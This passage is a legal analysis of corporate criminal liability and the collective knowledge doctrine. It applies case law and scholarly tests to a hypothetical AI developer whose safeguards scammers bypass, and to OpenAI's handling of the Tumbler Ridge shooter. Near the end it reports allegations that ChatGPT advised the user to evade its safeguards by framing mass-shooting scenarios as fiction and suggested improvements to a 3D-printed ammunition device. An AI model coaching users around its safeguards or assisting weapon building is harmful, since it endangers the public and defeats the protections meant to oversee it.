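On the other hand, refusing to combine anything across employees can let a badly run company escape liability. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis 2016) describes an English case about a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged it with manslaughter, but the case failed because no individual employee had been grossly negligent. Diamantis still thinks that the collective knowledge doctrine makes the existing problems with corporate liability worse.

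Collective intent is harder to defend than inference. Crudo and Schalkwyk (2017), in *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind*, explain that knowing enough is a question of quantity, while guilty intent is a question of quality. Two employees who each know a different half of the facts know all of them between them, but combining their innocent aims does not produce a criminal one.

Most courts that have considered the question agree. In a 1990 case about a bank accused of conspiracy, a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that companies have the collective knowledge of their employees but wrote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". But courts have not always been consistent. In 1986 a Louisiana judge held that fraud required an employee with the specific intent to defraud, then, without identifying any such employee, found a company had committed fraud because it was blind to obvious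 truths.

### The sick truck drivers

A 1974 trucking case is a better example of inference than *Bank of New England*. Too many drivers were calling in sick at T.I.M.E.-D.C.'s terminal in Winchester, Virginia, and the delays were costing the company money. In 1972 it began sending a letter recording an unexcused absence to drivers who called in sick and didn't produce a doctor's note. The company explained this policy only by word of mouth, and drivers were unsure what a letter would mean for their jobs.

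That September, driver Loring Nail's wife told the dispatcher that her husband had hurt his back. When Nail heard about the letter, he asked to return to the schedule and made a round trip to Baltimore. In October, Carlton Brown's wife told the same dispatcher that her husband had an ear infection. Brown called about three hours later and said he would work after all. He set off for Knoxville, but after 110 miles he vomited and could not continue.

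Under a federal regulation, a haulage company could not "require or permit" a driver to drive when illness made it unsafe, and a knowing and wilful breach was a crime. In *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.*, Judge Dalton (1974) convicted the company over Brown's journey, for which the penalty was $100, but acquitted it over Nail's. By the time Brown fell ill, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters, so the company had clear notice that drivers were worried about them. Dalton thought that this notice and the call from Brown's wife together gave the company enough information to know that Brown was unfit to drive.

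No one at the company appears to have connected the grievance with Brown's sudden decision to work. Dalton still held that the company knew, because he read earlier trucking cases to mean that a company knew about a violation if it had the means to detect it. That is close to saying that the company should have known, which is normally the test for negligence.

Dalton also set a low standard for wilfulness. The prosecution only had to prove that the company was "plainly indifferent" to the regulation, not that it had an evil purpose. He found this indifference in the company's "hands-off" attitude, which left drivers to decide whether they were fit to drive. The result is easier to accept because the company's new policy had created the pressure on its drivers. Without that policy, Dalton wrote, he would have agreed that the company could rely on what drivers told it about their health.

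### Scraps of innocent knowledge

The most important decision against the doctrine is a civil case. Science Applications International Corporation had two contracts to advise the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a possible rule about recycling and releasing radioactive materials, according to Gibson Dunn (2010). The government sued the company under the False Claims Act, alleging that it had claimed payment while knowing that it was breaking the contracts' conflict-of-interest terms. The Act allows the government to recover three times its losses. The trial judge gave the jury a collective knowledge instruction, and the jury found against the company.

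In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit overturned the False Claims Act judgment. In a passage that Nyquist and colleagues quote, the judges refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge "by piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who might never have been in contact. According to FindLaw's summary of the opinion in *US v. Science Apps. Int'l. Corp., No. 09-5385* (2010), the knowledge requirement was meant to catch fraudulent claims, not accidental or even negligent breaches of contract.

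The False Claims Act counts even reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. If facts scattered among employees cannot meet that standard in a civil case, prosecutors are unlikely to be able to use them to prove a crime that requires intent. But the court was interpreting only this statute, and another court could interpret a different one more broadly.

The judges also left open the possibility that the government could prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if a company's structure had prevented it from learning that its claims were false. The government would need evidence of why nobody had put the facts together, such as a manager's decision to keep two departments apart.

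The false-certificate example is loosely based on an earlier civil case, *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* (2003). The appeals court there also refused to combine different employees' innocent knowledge. But it did not require the employee who signed a certificate to be the one who knew it was false, because companies would then set up separate certifying offices whose staff knew nothing. Requiring one employee to have the guilty knowledge while allowing another to perform the act is a sensible compromise.

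### Pacific Gas and Electric, and FedEx

In 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. Federal prosecutors charged the company, but no individuals, with knowingly and wilfully violating pipeline safety rules. They told the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, that it could consider "the actions of all of its employees". PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever found a company wilful by combining the intent of different employees.

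The judge refused in December 2015. In his view, prosecutors had not invited the grand jurors to build intent out of "innocent pieces of information". PG&E had a legal duty to follow the safety rules. He held that a company can be said to wilfully disregard such a duty if its employees' knowledge shows that the company failed to meet it. The lawyer Steve Solow, whom Diamantis quotes, called this the first decided case in decades to hold a company liable on a theory of collective intent.

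That description is misleading. Nyquist and colleagues note that judges are very reluctant to dismiss charges because of mistakes before a grand jury, and that the trial jury received a different instruction in July 2016. Under that instruction, the jury could find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had, so it could not rely on collective intent. It convicted the company of five pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the investigation.

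The prosecution of FedEx over its deliveries for illegal online pharmacies raised the same issue. FedEx complained that the prosecutors' instructions had invited the grand jury to find a collective guilty mind. The prosecutors defended the instructions as being about knowledge. In April 2016 the judge rejected the complaint, partly because FedEx had not shown that the instructions went beyond knowledge. He added that FedEx had not identified any authority that cast doubt on instructions about collective knowledge or collective intent.

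Crudo and Schalkwyk find this ruling more surprising than the one against PG&E, because FedEx was accused of joining a drug conspiracy rather than neglecting a regulatory duty. But prosecutors dropped the case before the judge had to decide on a final instruction about intent, so the ruling only weakly supports applying collective intent to ordinary crimes.

### When aggregation has worked

Nyquist and colleagues identify three conditions in the federal cases where aggregating employees' knowledge helped to prove that a company had acted wilfully. The company had an express regulatory duty, the courts defined wilfulness broadly enough to include plain indifference or reckless disregard, and the facts suggested that the company had deliberately disregarded the rule.

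The duty matters most, because it also helps to limit what can be inferred from employees' knowledge. A bank that must report withdrawals above $10,000 has to add up a customer's cheques, and a haulage company that must keep sick drivers off the road has to find out whether they are sick. Such duties identify the few conclusions that the company was obliged to draw from what its employees knew, which a general law against fraud does not do.

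The duty also weakens the objection about negligence but does not remove it. A company that fails to connect facts it had a duty to connect has at least broken a rule, but it may have done so carelessly, which is why the courts' definition of wilfulness is so important. A test of plain indifference protects companies that made an honest mistake if it requires ignoring obvious signs, but it protects hardly any company if it requires only that the company could have done better.

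State courts have sometimes gone further than federal ones. A Massachusetts appeals court held in 2011 that employees' knowledge can be aggregated when an offence requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022 it used employees' collective knowledge to find probable cause that a maintenance company had knowingly broken a law against labour trafficking. That is a serious crime rather than a technical regulatory breach, although probable cause is much easier to establish than guilt. New Hampshire's highest court even used members' combined knowledge to prove recklessness when it upheld the 1997 conviction of a college fraternity whose members knew the facts about underage drinking.

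Commentators disagree about how widely courts accept the doctrine. Diamantis writes that few courts have adopted it, while Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have adopted it but rarely apply it. They may differ partly because judges can easily endorse the doctrine in a sentence without relying on it to decide a case.

### The Justice Department's 2025 position

The US Department of Justice has moved away from the doctrine. In June 2025 it told prosecutors working on foreign bribery cases to focus on individuals' misconduct and not to "attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said enforcement should not rely on "collective knowledge theories".

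In December 2025 Galeotti and the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, similarly said that in corporate cases generally, prosecutors should normally pursue a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's. Galeotti accepted there might be exceptions. Like Executive Order 14294, which discouraged strict liability prosecutions, the policy directs prosecutors towards people who were personally at fault.

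Nyquist and colleagues, writing in March 2026, still treated these statements as the department's position. They expected the policy to make little difference in court, where arguments based on collective intent had seldom succeeded, but thought prosecutors might stop using such arguments to pressure companies in settlement talks. They also advised companies to remain cautious, because a later administration could reverse the policy while older conduct can still be prosecuted, and because the policy does not bind the states. Prosecutors might also treat a company's isolated departments as a deliberate attempt to avoid knowing.

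### The company in the scam example

The invented statute in the impersonation-scam example made it a crime to release a model while knowing that scammers were getting past its safeguards. With pooling, the company knows about the 12% failure rate, the bypass, the waiting fix and the chief executive's approval. It still has to infer that scammers could use the bypass on the model it was releasing. That follows almost directly from the pooled facts, so a court that accepted inference at all would probably accept it here and convict the company.

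If the analyst knew that the new model would have the same safeguards, one employee already had all the necessary knowledge, and the court might not need to infer any of it. The court would only have to be willing to combine the analyst's knowledge with the chief executive's act, much as the judges did in the Westinghouse case. That was a civil case, however, and a criminal court might be stricter.

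Without the analyst's log, the company would be in a much better position. The evaluator's report showed that the safeguards were weak, but nobody at the company would have known that scammers were exploiting the weakness. The log has the same effect as the union grievance in the trucking case, which was the reason the company was convicted over Brown but acquitted over Nail.

Collective intent could not make the company in the example an accomplice to the fraud, because wanting to launch on time and wanting to release a model whose remaining risk seemed acceptable do not combine into wanting pensioners to lose their savings.

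It would be most useful if the company had an express duty, such as the seven-day deadline for closing a recorded bypass. If the legislature punished only wilful breaches of that deadline, prosecutors could try to prove plain indifference by showing that the company had no procedure for sending abuse reports to the people who approved releases, or had ignored similar reports before. A company that had a good procedure but lost one report would have a strong defence.

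A federal prosecutor who followed the 2025 policy would probably not bring either case without enough evidence to charge an individual, perhaps the product lead. A prosecutor in Massachusetts would have more freedom, but only if the state enacted such an offence and made knowledge sufficient for guilt.

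## Which scattered knowledge should count against a company

The main objection to simply adding up what employees know is that a large company would then "know" almost anything, including conclusions that nobody there could reasonably have drawn. If a developer's staff file 10,000 test results and abuse reports in a year, there are about 50 million pairs of documents, and any pair might reveal something that neither document reveals alone. Nobody could compare them all, but a prosecutor working backwards from a fraud needs to find only the two that mattered, and the connection will look easy to spot in hindsight.

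Diamantis uses a sum of money to show that having information isn't the same as knowing what it adds up to. Someone holding $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether they have five dollars, but doesn't know that the total is $4.94 until they add it up. Under respondeat superior, none of a company's scattered information counts as knowledge, while under the collective knowledge doctrine all of it might. He thinks that counting all of it punishes companies that were merely careless and pushes them to overspend on compliance. JPMorgan already has three times as many compliance officers as the FBI has agents.

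Several scholars have proposed narrower rules. They disagree mainly about whether it matters why nobody connected the facts.

### Effort and obviousness

Diamantis calls his own proposal a functional account. A company knows whatever any employee knows through the job, plus whatever follows from those facts, provided that the "inferential distance" is not too great. That distance depends on two things:

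- **Effort** is what it would have cost this company to build and run an information system that put an employee in a position to draw the conclusion.
- **Obviousness** is the proportion of comparable companies, judged by size, industry and similar features, whose systems would have allowed them to draw it.

The less effort a conclusion takes and the more obvious it is, the closer it comes to knowledge. To keep the test from turning into negligence, Diamantis requires that the conclusion was relatively effortless and that a "significant supermajority" of comparable companies could have reached it. Under a negligence test, it would be enough that an average company would have worked it out.

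He looked for a test in social epistemology, the philosophical study of what groups know, but found none that suited large companies. On one theory, a group knows a fact only if a significant percentage of its members do, which would make companies even harder to convict than they are now. Another theory allows a group to know something that no member knows, but only if every member would accept the reasons for believing it, so a company could avoid having any technical knowledge by hiring one untrained summer intern.

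The functional account has the advantage of adjusting as technology improves. When compliance software gets cheaper, drawing a conclusion takes less effort, so companies count as knowing more. AI developers would find it particularly hard to argue that the work was too expensive, since they could use their own models to review every abuse log overnight.

Diamantis concedes that trials would cost more and be harder to predict, because courts would need expert witnesses on compliance systems and industry practice. More seriously, obviousness depends on what a company's rivals do. If no developer sends reports of scams to the people who approve releases, the connection is not obvious for any of them, however simple it is. Diamantis would have regulators raise the industry's standards through rules and guidance, but until they did, a uniformly careless industry would be safe. And because there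 are only a handful of leading AI developers, a change in procedures at one or two of them could determine whether a rival is guilty.

The effort test has a similar weakness. A company with poor systems would need more effort to reach the same conclusion, so its neglect counts in its favour unless its rivals have better systems.

### Barriers that a manager built

The functional account pays little attention to motive, but the law already punishes some people who deliberately keep information apart. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents. It did not tell him that the fryer was a copy, and he missed the rival's patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could find the company wilfully blind because it believed that the fryer was probably patented and deliberately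 avoided finding out.

NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* applies the same idea to a company's internal structure. If an employee deliberately compartmentalises information to avoid liability, the government can prosecute the company for that employee's act. Because that employee has the guilty state of mind, the government doesn't need to combine what different employees knew.

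Hagemann and Grinstein argued in 1997 that wilful blindness also explains the collective knowledge cases, including *Bank of New England*. Elliott objects in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* that this is contradictory, because a company that already knows what its employees know cannot also be avoiding that knowledge. He is right if the whole company is treated as one mind. The contradiction disappears if a particular manager built the barrier to information, because that manager was avoiding what the staff knew.

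Wilful blindness applies only to someone who suspects a particular fact, so it may not cover a manager who expects some kind of wrongdoing and arranges never to hear about it.

Alexander Sarch, a professor of legal philosophy at the University of Surrey, has proposed a way to fill this gap. His example, described in Gould (2024), *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes*, is a company that sends a false report to a regulator. No employee knows that the report is false, but several have pieces of information that would together expose it, and senior managers have deliberately kept them from sharing those pieces. Sarch would let a court combine the pieces into a corporate state of mind, but only if senior management "demonstrably interferes with information flow to evade legal consequences".

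This restriction deals well with honest mistakes. The tax firm whose knowledgeable employee was off sick would not be guilty, because nobody had silenced that employee. A company also has little reason to object when a court connects facts that its own managers worked to keep apart.

But a manager can want to avoid legal trouble without knowing that a report is false, so a court would still be convicting the company of something slightly different from what its managers did. Sarch could reply that the law already accepts this kind of substitution when it treats wilful blindness as knowledge. Proof is a bigger obstacle, because managers have legitimate reasons to restrict information, and AI companies have unusually good ones, such as protecting users' private conversations and keeping dangerous test results from leaking. If prosecutors can prove that a manager's real aim was to evade the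 law, they may often be able to convict that manager in the ordinary way. The proposal also doesn't cover companies that never thought about who needed to know what.

### Reporting systems too crude for the law

In some businesses, crimes happen without anyone planning them. According to the economist Dan Davies, bank executives before the 2008 financial crisis set unrealistically high profit targets and underinvested in their legal and compliance departments. They did not have to tell anyone to commit fraud or keep quiet about it.

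Elliott wants courts to judge how such companies regulate themselves. He draws on management cybernetics, a field founded by Stafford Beer that studies how large organisations control their own behaviour. A thermostat reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold", which is all it needs to control a heater. Companies also have to discard information, because managers cannot follow everything that happens, so they rely on routine rules to pick out what matters. A bank whose rules flag only single transactions above $10,000 discards the information it needs to spot several smaller ones that add up to more.

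On this account, jurors may combine employees' knowledge if the company's rules were too crude to do what the law required. The combined knowledge is meant to show that the company had the information it needed to comply but lacked an adequate system for using it, not that the company had a mind. The tax firm could defend itself by proving that the employee's silence broke its policies and that staff normally followed those policies. It would have to prove both, because otherwise a company could rely on written policies that its staff ignored.

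The test works best where a regulation specifies what a company must do, because a court can then work out what information the company needed. For general crimes such as fraud, Elliott suggests looking at best practice in the industry, whether the company repeatedly failed to catch the same kind of crime, and how easily it could have redesigned its rules to do so.

One objection is that a company with an inadequate system is negligent, whereas the offence requires knowledge. Elliott acknowledges the complaint that broad theories of corporate guilt stretch criminal statutes, but replies that legislators wrote those statutes for human beings and that corporate liability is meant to make companies prevent their own crimes. That is a good reason for a legislature to punish companies that run inadequate systems, but a weaker one for a court to treat an inadequate system as knowledge.

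### Finding intention in a system

The legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company's systems, policies and practices reveal its state of mind, a theory she calls systems intentionality. On this view, a harmful system can show more than carelessness. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, describes her as inferring a real intention to offend from systems that lead employees to do wrong. The idea is attractive because people usually design systems to achieve something. If a company keeps running a system after its effects are plain, it is hard to believe that those effects are accidental.

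Australia's highest court used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners* (2024), a civil case brought by the consumer regulator. A college had dropped two checks that used to catch unsuitable or unwilling students before they ran up debts. The court accepted, in a passage quoted in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), that the actions of automated processes or individuals can count as the company's conduct, provided they arise from a system built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company".

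Krook applies systems intentionality to AI agents that plan crimes and hire people online to carry out parts of them. Often nobody at the developer will have foreseen the particular crime. He suggests that a developer with a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no process for testing its product has a reckless state of mind. Krook calls systems intentionality an existing Australian standard, whereas Horder presents it as Bant's argument. Krook accepts that applying it to AI developers would require changes to civil and criminal law.

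His inference does not always hold, because recklessness normally requires awareness of a risk, and a developer that never tested its agent may not have thought about the risk. The inference is much stronger against a developer that tested the agent, found serious failures, and kept using a release process that ignored test results.

Horder objects to theories of this kind on two grounds. First, if the bad practices were confined to a small part of an otherwise well-run company, convicting it of an intentional crime misrepresents what it did. Second, a system or culture is a continuing state of affairs, while a fraud is a particular act at a particular time, so a culture can explain why someone committed the fraud but cannot be the fraud itself. The second objection is a good argument against treating a system as the whole crime. It has less force in the scam example, where the act is the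 chief executive's approval of the release and the court would use the system only to establish the company's state of mind.

### The statutes in Canada, Australia and England

In 2004, Canada changed its Criminal Code to treat negligence offences separately from other offences. *When AI Kills*, by the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, explains how the rules might apply to AI. For negligence, section 22.1 lets a court add together the conduct of several employees or contractors. The company is guilty if the responsible senior officer also fell markedly below the expected standard of care, or if its senior officers did so collectively. For all other offences that require fault, section 22.2 requires that a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit the company, took part in the crime, directed others to commit it, or knew about it and failed to take reasonable steps to stop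 it.

Canadian law adds up the carelessness of different people in a company when deciding whether the company is guilty, but not their knowledge. The distinction makes sense because several small lapses can amount to a serious one, but when two people each know half of a secret, there may be nobody who knows all of it. The mining company Detour Gold pleaded guilty to criminal negligence after a sodium cyanide leak killed an employee. According to CIPPIC, the company had failed to focus on the risk from cyanide that was not in gas form, and could have avoided the death if it had done so.

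Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further. A company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove that it did so by showing that it had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, in the words Horder quotes. A practice in the relevant part of the company can be enough, so his worry about blaming a whole company for one bad department applies here. The Code also lets courts aggregate employees' conduct to find negligence, and the evidence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for passing relevant information to the right people. That describes the scam example almost exactly, but the provision applies only to offences of negligence.

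Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, England's senior-manager rule applied only to economic crimes committed within the manager's actual or apparent authority. The law firm Willkie explains that section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 repealed that rule and replaced it with one that covers every kind of offence, including computer misuse and breaches of data protection law.

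The rule applies to companies of every size, and good compliance procedures are no defence. Osborne Clarke warns that a company can be guilty even when it was the victim of its senior manager's crime. The change is large, but Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that section 250 passed through Parliament quietly and without amendment. The Home Office presented it mainly as a deterrent that would not necessarily lead to more cases, according to Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026).

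The 2023 Act defined a senior manager as someone with a significant role in deciding how to run "the whole or a substantial part" of the company's activities, or in running them. Horder complains that there are few criteria for deciding who qualifies, except in regulated industries that must name their senior managers. He thinks the housing manager whose dishonesty was once not enough to convict his company would probably count today. At an AI company, the head of product would probably count too, but an abuse analyst would not.

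None of this helps when knowledge is scattered, because a single senior manager must still have committed the whole offence. Sarch made his proposal in response to the 2023 Act, and the 2026 Act does not close this gap.

### The tests applied to the impersonation scam

The invented offence in the impersonation-scam example was releasing a model while knowing that scammers could bypass its safeguards and were doing so. In the original version, the evaluator's and analyst's reports never reached the chief executive, but nobody had tried to keep the reports apart. In a variation, the chief executive had told the teams not to share their findings with one another, months before scammers discovered the bypass.

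| Test | Company's guilt in the original example | Company's guilt after the order not to share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple aggregation, with inference | Guilty | Guilty |
| Diamantis's functional account | Guilty only if nearly all comparable developers could have connected the reports | The same, except that connecting them would have taken even less effort |
| Wilful blindness | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the chief executive suspected that scammers were getting through |
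| Sarch's restricted aggregation | Not guilty | Guilty if the order was meant to evade the law |
| Elliott's cybernetic account | Guilty if normal procedures left live abuse out of release decisions | Guilty |
| Bant's systems intentionality | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Canada, section 22.2 | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the chief executive was wilfully blind |
| Australia, corporate culture | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
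| England, section 250 | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless a senior manager was wilfully blind |

Of the alternatives to simple aggregation, only the functional and cybernetic accounts have a good chance of producing a conviction in the original example. Someone could easily have connected the two reports by copying the analyst's log to whoever wrote the chief executive's summary. Obviousness is harder to prove. Developers' published frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a prosecutor might struggle to show that nearly all developers send reports of ordinary scams to the person approving a release. On Elliott's account, the company would risk conviction if its standard summary didn't provide for reports of live abuse, but it would have a good defence if staff normally included them and someone had overlooked this one.

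The tests differ on whether the motive for the order not to share findings matters. Suppose the chief executive says the order was meant to prevent leaks before the launch. If that is true, it is a complete defence under Sarch's test. On the cybernetic account, the motive makes no difference, because the company's system was unable to pass on a warning whatever the reason for the order. For Bant, the motive would be useful evidence of the system's purpose. An Australian court might convict even if the motive was innocent, because a policy that "led to" the breach can be enough.

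The functional account gives the strangest result. An order to keep the teams apart may be the most blameworthy act in the example, yet on this account it matters only because withdrawing it would have been no burden. Diamantis could add deliberate obstruction as a third factor, but he would be borrowing that idea from Sarch.

Timing matters most in England and Canada. The chief executive gave the order before the bypass existed, so the order could not have been meant to avoid confirming a suspicion about it. The company would escape liability even if an email showed that the chief executive wanted to be able to deny everything later. If the chief executive had heard a rumour about the scammers a week before the release and then told the analyst to stop reporting, that would be wilful blindness, and both the chief executive and the company would probably be guilty under the ordinary rules.

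This is the best argument for Sarch's proposal, because an executive who plans ahead should not be treated more leniently than one who panics. For a serious offence that requires knowledge, his limit also seems safer than the functional or cybernetic account, because it requires proof that someone senior abused their control over information.

The other two accounts would be more useful if the invented offence required only negligence. A Canadian or Australian court could then consider the unshared reports, the postponed fix and the thin summary together. The effort needed to connect the reports, other developers' practices and the quality of the company's procedures would be good evidence of whether it had been careless. The court would not have to pretend that the company knew something nobody there had worked out.

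## What an AI company knew: the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, several OpenAI employees apparently had all the important facts, unlike anyone at the company in the impersonation-scam example. They read one user's violent conversations with ChatGPT, and the company banned her without telling the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The decision was about one user rather than the release of a model, but it is a rare public example of how an AI company handled a specific warning.

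### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February 2026 that an automated system had detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the policy. It did not refer her because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

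Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect. The company discovered the account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

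In April the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. His apology shows that he regretted the decision, but it does not establish what anyone at OpenAI had expected Van Rootselaar to do.

### What newspapers reported and plaintiffs allege

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web's summary, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). O'Leary did not mention this disagreement in her letter.

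By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in California from survivors, victims' families, the province of British Columbia and the local school district. The plaintiffs claim that two reviewers considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Some plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

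The most specific allegation came on 2 September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 new complaints that blamed Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships. One complaint alleged that Lehane, or someone who reported to him, had made the decision against the investigators' advice and that Altman had ratified it. The plaintiff's lawyers made this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but cannot yet prove it directly.

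Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department reported to him, and denied that politics or public relations had played any part.

No court has tested either version. The claim that some staff wanted a referral is better supported than the claim about Lehane, because the *Journal* reported it independently and OpenAI agrees that it considered a referral.

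The public also knows only part of what the reviewers read. The American magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction, and had later suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. The reviewers may have seen those exchanges if they were on the banned account, but if they were on the second account, perhaps nobody at OpenAI saw them before the shooting. On 3 December a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to keep all of the chats sealed, so the public may soon learn more.

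### The referral threshold

OpenAI's original test for reporting users to the police required planning that was both credible and imminent. Many people, including novelists and unhappy teenagers, write about violence without intending any, and a strict test helps avoid sending police to their homes. But the test was poorly suited to identifying someone who planned slowly or kept the details to herself.

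O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user might now qualify for referral without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June.

This is not an admission that the original decision was careless, and courts are rightly wary of treating an improvement as proof of earlier fault, since that would discourage companies from improving. The dates are more awkward for OpenAI. Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier. If the looser criteria were in force by the time of the shooting, OpenAI had a record of an account that met them, and apparently nobody went back to check. A week after O'Leary's letter,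 the minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

### Is anyone investigating the company?

As of early December 2026, no police force had announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge. The RCMP (2026) said in October that it was still investigating the shooting and actively considering further charges in Canada. It named no company as a suspect. It was discussing a charge against a resident of Bellingham, Washington, whom American prosecutors accuse of conspiring to commit murder.

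That leaves open the possibility of charges against OpenAI, but it is not evidence that any are coming. Florida's investigation, by contrast, is expressly about OpenAI. Some of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter, but they allege a civil wrong and seek damages.

### Was there a duty to report her?

A company does not normally commit a crime by keeping quiet about what a customer might do. According to The Next Web, Canada had no law in April 2026 requiring AI companies to report threats they found.

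The plaintiffs are therefore trying to establish a duty under California civil law. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that required psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT was a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. In December it added that the therapist's duty applies to a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

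The point about licences is less persuasive. Therapists have this duty because they learn of dangers in confidence and can act on them, and OpenAI employed a team of investigators to find and assess such dangers. The point about identifiable victims could be much stronger, depending on whether the chats named a person or a school. The First Amendment argument seems to fit ChatGPT's answers better than the company's silence towards the police.

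A win for the plaintiffs would establish only civil negligence. Canada's offence of criminal negligence can cover a failure to act, but only if the law imposed a duty to act and the defendant showed wanton or reckless disregard for other people's safety. Canada's rule for combining the carelessness of several employees would help prosecutors only after they had established that duty.

A legislature could make it an offence to fail to report threats of violence. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge Canada to bring consumer chatbots under its planned online safety law. American federal law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, and punishes those that knowingly and wilfully fail to do so. Threats of violence would be harder to legislate for, because an abusive image is usually illegal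 whatever the sender intended, while a violent paragraph could be a plan or a short story. A workable offence would probably have to specify what triggers a report, such as a trained reviewer's written conclusion that a threat is credible.

### What would adding up the knowledge change?

If that offence had existed in June 2025, prosecutors would hardly have needed the collective knowledge doctrine. The reviewers knew what Van Rootselaar had written, and under respondeat superior a court could attribute one reviewer's knowledge to the company.

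The disagreement was over what the conversations meant. Suppose two reviewers thought the threat was credible and a manager who had read the same chats thought it was not. Pooling their knowledge would add nothing, and there is no sensible way to pool opposite conclusions. The reviewers also could not have known that she would carry out an attack. At most they believed the risk was high enough to call the police, and awareness of a risk is closer to recklessness than to knowledge. Plaintiffs who allege that OpenAI *knew* she was planning the attack are therefore claiming considerably more than that its staff were alarmed.

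A court would instead have to decide whose judgement counted. Under the American rule, it might attribute a reviewer's awareness of the danger to the company even though a manager honestly disagreed. That would be an odd result, because the company's guilty mind would come from the employees who tried hardest to prevent the deaths. The English rule and the Canadian rule for offences other than negligence avoid this by focusing on senior people. Under those rules, much would depend on who made the decision and why. An executive who accepted that the threat was credible but stayed silent to protect the company's image would look reckless, while one who applied the threshold in good faith and got it wrong would be negligent at most.

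The responsible officer doctrine would make motives less important. If a strict liability statute had required a report, a prosecutor would have looked for the officer with authority over referrals. The dispute about Lehane would then mainly be about whether the investigators reported to Lehane, and according to Kwon they did not.

Aggregating employees' knowledge could have mattered more in the months after the ban. If OpenAI had already loosened its criteria, some employees knew the new test and others knew what was in the banned account, but perhaps nobody had put the two together. Someone would have had to reopen an old case to infer that she now qualified for referral. Under Diamantis's functional account, the question is how easily OpenAI could have drawn that conclusion, which would depend on how many closed cases it had and whether comparable companies recheck theirs when they change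 a policy.

### Flags that nobody read

People read the flagged conversations in June 2025, so OpenAI cannot say that only its software had detected them. A company with hundreds of millions of users will also have flagged conversations that no employee ever reads. The collective knowledge doctrine combines what employees know, so it does not cover conversations that only a classifier has processed. A classifier is software that sorts conversations into categories such as violent planning.

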